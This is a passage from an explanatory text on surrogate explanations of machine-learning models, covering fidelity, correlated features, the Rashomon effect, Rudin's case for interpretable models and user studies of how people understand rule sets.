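A fidelity score applies to inputs like those in the test, and fidelity can change quickly beyond them. For example, Eshbaugh's network and its linear surrogate learned only from the middle 80% of the income range in the Californian housing data. Fidelity was low for the poorest tenth but hardly changed for the richest tenth, and the original score could not have been used to predict this difference.

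The steady fidelity in the richest tenth was misleading in a different way. The network's typical error there rose from 0.52 to 0.93, making it less accurate than the surrogate, whose error was 0.84. Someone who monitored only fidelity would not have noticed that the network had become unreliable.

An analyst without enough real cases may test a surrogate on invented ones, but some of these may be impossible. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* reports that adding random noise to the details of real people in census records produced impossible people 73% of the time, for instance with negative capital gains. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. A fidelity score from such a test would mostly measure how well the surrogate matches the model on people who cannot exist.

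State and colleagues estimate the fidelity of some individual rules by drawing 10,000 points evenly from the region each rule describes. This gives an estimate even where there are few real cases, but they warn that the estimate ignores correlations and may differ from fidelity on real data.

### The same predictions for different reasons

Fidelity compares predictions, so it cannot show whether an explanation and a model reach their predictions in the same way. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can have perfect fidelity without using the feature the black box uses. In their proof, two features are always equal. The black box tests whether the second feature is at least 0, while the explanation applies the same test to the first.

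Features need not be identical for this to be a problem. If both are normally distributed around 0 with a correlation of $\rho$, the two tests agree in a share of cases equal to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An explanation that names the wrong feature can still have a fidelity of about 0.90 if that feature has a correlation of 0.95 with the one the model uses, and about 0.95 if the correlation is 0.99. These scores are as high as those of many published surrogates. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that high-fidelity explanations can lead people to trust a black box more than they should.

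The income model in *REASONX* shows how easily readers can draw the wrong conclusion. State and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the surrogate tree matched it for 92.1% of people held out from training. They compared this surrogate with a tree of the same depth that they had trained on people's true incomes. For one person, both trees predicted a high income, but with different rules:

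- Tree trained on true incomes: if capital gains are above 7,055.5 and age is above 20, then high income.
- Surrogate: if capital gains are above 7,073.5 and the education score is at most 12.5, then high income.

State and colleagues conclude that XGBoost relies on education here, whereas the directly trained tree relies on age. The surrogate does not support this claim about XGBoost, because it shows only that a question about education helped a small tree reproduce XGBoost's predictions. XGBoost may use age, education or both for this person. The surrogate rule's fidelity of 0.994 also measures only how often their predictions match. A better test would be to change the person's age or education, run XGBoost again and see whether its prediction changes.

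The education condition would also be a strange reason for a high income, since a score of 12.5 or less means the person has no bachelor's degree. It is probably in the rule only because the tree splits on education somewhere on the path to this end point. People with a degree and the same capital gains may well get the same prediction.

Correlated features are one source of a wider problem that statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which many different models can fit the same data about equally well. In *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) count all the rule sets that score below a chosen limit, where the score is a set's error plus a penalty for each rule. In two of their experiments on the COMPAS rearrest data, they found 2,003 and 1,409 such sets. The sets used different features and differed considerably in how they treated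 men and women.

"About equally well" is a loose standard here. In one of the collections, accuracy ranged from 56% to 65%. The data contain 1.232 people who were not rearrested for each person who was, so predicting no rearrest for everybody would be right 55% of the time, and the worst sets in the collection are barely better than that. A stricter standard would leave fewer sets.

Ciaperoni and colleagues trained their models on true outcomes, not on a black box's predictions. But training a surrogate is the same task with different labels, so an analyst should expect many surrogates to have nearly equal fidelity too. Palar and colleagues describe the consequence in engineering, where equally accurate surrogates of the same simulation can lead to conflicting explanations of the physics.

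Common tests of explanations can miss differences in how much each feature matters to a model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) considers two models that add up two weighted features and make similar predictions. The first feature might matter slightly more than the second in one model and vastly more in the other. Several standard measures of explanation quality depend only on the features' order of importance or on whether their effects are positive, so the same explanation gets a perfect score for both models.

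One way to deal with the problem is to examine the whole collection of rule sets. Ciaperoni and colleagues scramble one feature at a time, measure how much each set's score falls, and report the smallest and largest effect across all the sets. A random sample of 400 sets gave nearly the same ranges as all 2,003. If every near-equal surrogate depends on a feature, an analyst has a better reason to suspect that the black box does too. This is not proof, because all the surrogates might use a feature that is only a proxy for another.

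### Rudin's argument against surrogates

These problems are the basis of Rudin's case for giving up surrogates in high-stakes decisions. The argument has five main premises:

1. A surrogate must be wrong about the black box somewhere, since otherwise it could replace it.
2. People who rely on the surrogate do not know where it is wrong, so they cannot fully trust any of its explanations.
3. Even where its predictions are right, its reasons may not be the black box's.
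4. When the features are meaningful, there is usually an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.
5. When the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building an interpretable one.

Rudin concludes that such decisions should use models that are interpretable by design.

The first premise holds for any black box worth keeping. Four rules match the model $x_1 \times x_2$ perfectly, so the rules can replace it. The exception is a simple model that its owner keeps secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS may be one, because its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it.

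The second premise is too strong for anyone who can run both models. A bank can compare the surrogate's output with the black box's for each applicant and withhold the surrogate's explanation whenever the two disagree. Some applicants then get no explanation, but nobody gets one that contradicts the bank's decision. This does not help outsiders who have only the surrogate, and it does not answer the third premise, which the examples of correlated features support.

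The fourth premise matters most, because without it the argument shows only that surrogates are flawed, not that something better exists. Rudin's evidence comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Understanding the models helped the team find errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

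State and colleagues' income data suggest that whether a simple model matches a black box's accuracy can depend on which black box it is compared with. A tree of depth three had an accuracy of 0.802, practically the same as a random forest's 0.804 and not far below a neural network's 0.814, but XGBoost reached 0.851. A better interpretable model might close some of that gap, since a tree with at most eight end points is very limited.

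Rudin supports the fifth premise with the example of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake, and neither a judge nor a defendant can easily see how a mistake affected the score. A bank or court that adds a surrogate to a black box must also check two models for errors instead of one.

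### Replies to Rudin

Some critics reject the fourth premise. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many real problems are too complex for interpretable models. It cites the view of Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can understand how it reaches them. Rudin, however, proposes a rule against black boxes only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and concedes that some applications might need a black box, though Rudin had not come across such an application. Both sides could therefore accept an opaque model that clearly saves more lives, but they disagree about how often that happens.

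Language models are the hardest case for Rudin, because a short list of rules can't do tasks like writing an essay. Researchers have begun to build some interpretability into these models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that fixes in advance a set of concepts and a way to attribute outputs to them. Two training runs still produce different models, but people can interpret both in the same terms. This is a much weaker form of interpretability than a list of ten rules provides, because people can't follow the whole model.

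Another reply is that surrogates can be useful even though they are wrong somewhere. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them with scientific models, which leave things out on purpose and still help people understand the world. This holds only if users know where the approximation fails. *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly recommends marking the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

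The five rules for $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ meet this condition. Within each strip, the rule's threshold is never more than 0.1 from the model's, so the rules are always right when the sum is below 0.9 or above 1.1, which covers 81% of cases. They are wrong in about a quarter of the remaining 19%. "Reliable except for borderline cases" is far more useful to a reader than "95% faithful". The rules are also much better than a surrogate that is equally faithful overall but makes all its mistakes on one small group. For a real black box, an analyst has to use test cases to estimate where the explanation is reliable, and small groups may have too few cases for a good estimate.

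*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* adds that interpretable models are simplifications too. This is true, but it does not answer Rudin's argument, because an interpretable model simplifies only the world, while a surrogate also simplifies the model that makes the decision.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that doctors trust colleagues whose explanations do not retrace how they reached a judgement. It cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system found lung lesions with accuracy 4.7 percentage points higher when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the system. This is evidence for local explanations and may not carry over to a set of rules for a whole model. The paper recommends that doctors combine approximate explanations with other information, such as how reliable the system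 is and which cases it is known to handle badly, and does not claim that the explanations justify a decision on their own.

Finally, *No silver bullet* questions how much Rudin's alternative achieves. Even an explanation read directly from a decision tree can contain redundant conditions. The small lending tree described earlier predicts default only for applicants with a missed payment and an income under 40,000. The path for an applicant with a missed payment and an income of 50,000 contains both facts, but the income alone guarantees a prediction of no default. In a large tree, many conditions on a path may be redundant. A program can quickly remove them, and because it works on the actual model, the shorter explanation loses no fidelity.

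## Do people understand a model better with these explanations?

Most researchers would assume that shortening a rule by cutting redundant conditions makes it easier to understand, but they rarely have direct evidence. A learning algorithm may compare thousands of rule sets in one search, too many to test each one with users, so it needs a measure it can compute. The number of rules and the number of predicates are easy to count, but they are only proxies for comprehensibility.

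### What a count leaves out

Take two decision trees with eight end points each. In the first, every case has to answer three questions. The second is a chain of seven questions. Half of the remaining cases stop after each of the first six, and the seventh question settles the rest. The average number of questions in the second tree is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{4} \times 2 + \dots + \frac{1}{64} \times 6 + \frac{1}{64} \times 7 \approx 1.98$$

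The trees are the same size, but the second is easier for most cases and much harder for the one in 64 that needs all seven questions.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, found that this difference matters to readers. They asked 69 people, both novices and data-mining experts, 98 questions about trees of various shapes. How deep a person had to go into the tree to answer a question mattered most, a factor researchers usually overlook. This supports how Lakkaraju and colleagues measured decision lists, where a rule's length includes the predicates of all the rules above it.

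### Four tests of understanding

Researchers can measure comprehensibility directly by giving people an explanation and a task. For a bank's lending model, the task might be to:

- predict what the model will decide about a particular applicant, which researchers call simulation
- describe which applicants the model refuses
- notice when the model is wrong about an applicant
- make better lending decisions with the explanation than without it.

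In both the 47-student comparison of decision sets with decision lists and the MUSE study, participants had to predict and describe a model's behaviour. These tasks are convenient because researchers can mark the answers against the explanation itself. Testing whether people can spot a model's errors or make good decisions requires an independent standard, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans.

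With a surrogate, the errors of the rules add to those of the reader. Suppose there are two classes, a person applies the rules correctly with probability $r$, and the rules have a fidelity of $f$. If the two kinds of error are independent, the person predicts the black box correctly with probability

$$rf + (1 - r)(1 - f)$$

The second part covers the cases where two mistakes cancel out. If someone reads the rules correctly 95% of the time and the rules have a fidelity of 0.90, that person is right about the black box 86% of the time. The gap can be much larger in practice. In the test of GloVE's rules, people predicted only 60% of the judge's verdicts.

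### Which kinds of complexity slow people down?

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, changed one property of a decision set at a time. They told participants that a machine learning system had learned which foods or medicines suited individual aliens, but the researchers had written the rules by hand. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. For each question, they received three observations about an alien and had to choose a suitable food or medicine, check one that the system supposedly recommended, or say whether their answer would change if one observation were different.

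One of the properties was the number of newly defined concepts. For example, one line in a bank's rules might define "stretched" as "large loan and low income, or no savings", so that later rules could use the word. The table gives the estimated extra seconds per correct answer.

| Change to the decision set | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
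| One more concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining the concepts by name instead of writing them out | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added eight or nine seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24. The effects of concepts were statistically significant in both settings, the effects of length in only one, and the effect of repetition in neither. People were also faster when the rules spelled out a concept every time than when people had to look up its definition, although the definitions made each rule shorter.

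The comparison between lines and concepts is somewhat uneven, because people could skip irrelevant lines but Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that they had to use every concept. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about the usual measures of size, which treat all predicates alike. An analyst can shorten a set of rules by adding a feature such as the ratio of loan size to income. A banker already knows that ratio, but a borrower may need more time to learn it than the shorter rules save.

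None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. In contrast, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found that people made more mistakes as the number of operations needed to run a model increased. Its 1,000 participants had to predict a model's output and say how it would change if the input changed slightly. The choice of participants may explain part of the disagreement. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed data from only about 370, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, and they told everyone to put accuracy before speed. Complex explanations probably make careful people slower and hurried people less accurate.

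The type of question also made a large difference to speed and accuracy. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed observation than to choose a food or medicine, and their odds of answering correctly were about a fifth as high. Someone who is refused a loan and wants to know what would have changed the decision is asking this harder kind of question.

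### Rules in columns

The same rules can also be easier or harder to use depending on their layout. A decision table gives each feature its own column. The small lending tree from earlier would look like this:

| Missed payment | Income at least 40,000 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| no | any | repay |
| yes | yes | repay |
| yes | no | default |

Every applicant fits exactly one row, so the rows need no order, tie-break or default class.

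Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables with decision trees and two kinds of rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, which they also found the easiest to use.

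Other formats have worked better in other experiments, so no format seems to be best for every task. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1992 study in which trees worked better than tables for following investment strategies. It also cites an experiment in which indented if-then-else text worked better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions for a given action.

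One advantage of tables is that they put all the conditions on a feature in the same place. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, tested this separately from the other differences between formats. They showed 338 people the same 18 rules for predicting diabetes, either as text or with each feature in its own column. In a pilot study, people had guessed the answers from what they already knew about diabetes, so the researchers renamed features such as age and BMI after minerals. Such guessing may also have raised scores in studies that used familiar diseases, including the 47-student study.

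When the rules were written as ordinary text, people took over 40 seconds to answer questions such as what the rules matching a high calcium level most often predict. Arranging the rules in columns saved about 19 seconds. On questions in the other direction, such as which magnesium level is most common among the rules that predict high risk, columns saved 7 to 11 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed. Replacing the words in the columns with coloured symbols saved at most another four seconds. All of these questions required people to compare rules, so the benefit may be smaller for someone who only wants to check one applicant against one rule.

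### Rules as pictures

Some systems combine columns with pictures of the data. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) is one, designed for experts such as doctors who have to work with a black box but know little about machine learning. It first trains a decision list as a surrogate, using invented cases that the black box has labelled. To keep these cases realistic, it reproduces the combinations of categories in the data and draws numerical values close to those of real cases with the same combination. This preserves more of the correlations between features than TREPAN does by drawing each feature independently.

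RuleMatrix then draws the list as a grid with a row for each rule and a column for each feature. The drawing adds several things to the text:

- Each condition appears as a shaded range on a small chart of the feature's values, so a reader can see how many cases satisfy it.
- A stream of cases runs down the left side and loses a branch at every rule, which makes the order of the list visible.
- Each row ends with the rule's fidelity and the black box's errors on the cases that the rule covers.

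The last of these lets a reader tell whether a rule misdescribes the black box or correctly describes one of its mistakes. However, RuleMatrix marks any fidelity above 80% in green, so a rule that disagrees with the black box on almost a fifth of its cases can still look reliable.

Ming and colleagues tested the system on nine people, most of them computer science students, using a list of 20 rules that imitated a neural network for predicting diabetes. After a short tutorial, the participants had to find particular rules, judge which ones were reliable, and predict what the network would do. Of their 126 answers, 120 were correct. Nobody answered the same questions from a plain list of rules, so the study shows that people can learn to read the visualisation but doesn't test whether it is better than text.

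The researchers also used RuleMatrix themselves to improve a network. The rules helped them find a group of 62 patients for whom the network was right only 56% of the time. They added 31 extra copies of cases from this group to the training data, and average accuracy on test patients rose from 72.4% to 75.5%, or about six more correct predictions among 192 patients. They did not try adding 31 copies of other patients' cases instead, so it is unclear whether choosing this group mattered.

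SuRE, a system by Yuan, Barr and colleagues, draws rules as a tree. It trains a random forest on the black box's predictions, keeps the branches that meet the user's limits on length, fidelity and coverage, and selects a small set of rules from them. It then joins rules that begin with the same condition. For example, "low income and missed payment" and "low income and no job" become two branches from "low income". The tree can begin with several different conditions, which allows shorter rules than an ordinary decision tree, where every case is first tested on the same condition. On most of the ten datasets tested, rules with no more than two conditions could cover nearly all the cases at a minimum fidelity of 85% per rule. Coverage fell sharply as the required fidelity approached 90%.

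In the drawing, each condition is a square in its feature's column. The size of the square shows how many cases remain, its colours show how the black box classifies them, and shading marks the black box's mistakes. A reader can follow a path downwards and see how each added condition changes the mix of predictions, while a line of text gives only the final result. In a test with 24 students who had some experience of machine learning, 97% of the answers were correct, but again there was no comparison with plain text.

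Yuan, Barr and colleagues also watched seven people from a bank (three data scientists, three research scientists and a software engineer) use SuRE to study a model of loan defaults. The participants thought aloud and switched between the tree and two text versions of the rules. They almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, although longer rules were on the screen. If other experts work the same way, the rules with which MUSE reached 80% fidelity are far too long for them, at an average of ten predicates each. Several participants wanted to change a threshold and see whether the prediction changed, which SuRE could not do. The researchers recorded the participants' questions but did not score their conclusions about the model.

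### Better predictions, but not better decisions

Being able to predict what a model will do should help people decide when to trust it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model added up weighted features, so its weights were a complete global explanation. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only a black box. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers designed both versions to give the same rounded prices for typical apartments, so that only the presentation differed.

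The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each apartment, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following them more closely would have improved their estimates, because on typical apartments the model was more accurate than the people who used it.

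The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights could have worked out why, yet they corrected the price less than people who saw the model as a black box. They also made larger errors on a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the US average, gave the same results.

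For the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate every price before they saw the model, and measured how far its prediction $m$ moved them from their first estimate $u_1$ to their final estimate $u_2$:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,100,000 and changes the estimate to $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. By this measure, the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box had about the same influence. But people who saw the weights were better at correcting the model's mistakes than their counterparts in the earlier experiments, possibly because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

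The fourth experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers added a note pointing out the strange combination of rooms, people who saw the weights were at almost no disadvantage. The weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. A bank could apply this by flagging unusual applicants and asking loan officers to record their own judgement before they see the model's rules.

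These participants were lay people using a linear formula, so the results may not carry over to doctors with a decision set. But expertise doesn't guarantee understanding. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about two popular tools, one that plots the curves of a generalised additive model and one that plots SHAP values. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. People can misread an explanation even when it is exact, as the curves of an additive model are.

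These results are consistent with the studies in which people answered questions about rules quickly and correctly. However, they show that such answers are weak evidence that an explanation will help people rely on a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which is what most developers want it to do.

### Are shorter rules always clearer?

People usually work through a short rule faster, but they do not necessarily find it more convincing. When researchers asked crowd workers to judge how plausible rules were, the workers showed no strong preference for short rules, and on some subjects they slightly preferred long ones.

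One possible cause is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. Their participants read about a politically active woman named Linda, and most judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Being a feminist fits the description of Linda, so adding it makes the statement sound more typical of her. In the same way, an extra condition that fits a reader's idea of a bad borrower could make a rule more convincing.

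A preference for the longer rule can also be reasonable. Suppose 200 of a bank's applicants have missed a payment, and the model predicts default for 100 of them. Of the 200, 40 also have a large loan, and the model predicts default for 36 of those. The rule "if missed payment, then default" matches the model for 50% of the applicants it covers, while "if missed payment and large loan, then default" matches it for 90%. The longer rule is more reliable but covers only 36 of the 100 predicted defaults. Someone who asks only which rule sounds right may not notice how little it covers.

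Leaving details out of an explanation can make a system harder to understand, but including them can make people rely on it too much. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study of a recommendation system in which complete explanations were important for users to form an accurate idea of how it worked. They also cite a 2015 study of systems that advise doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance on the advice, while short explanations or none had the opposite effects.

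Optimising for plausibility would be dangerous. An algorithm that favoured plausible rules might have left out the rule about asthma and pneumonia, which doctors would have found implausible, and the researchers would then have had no warning about the neural network.
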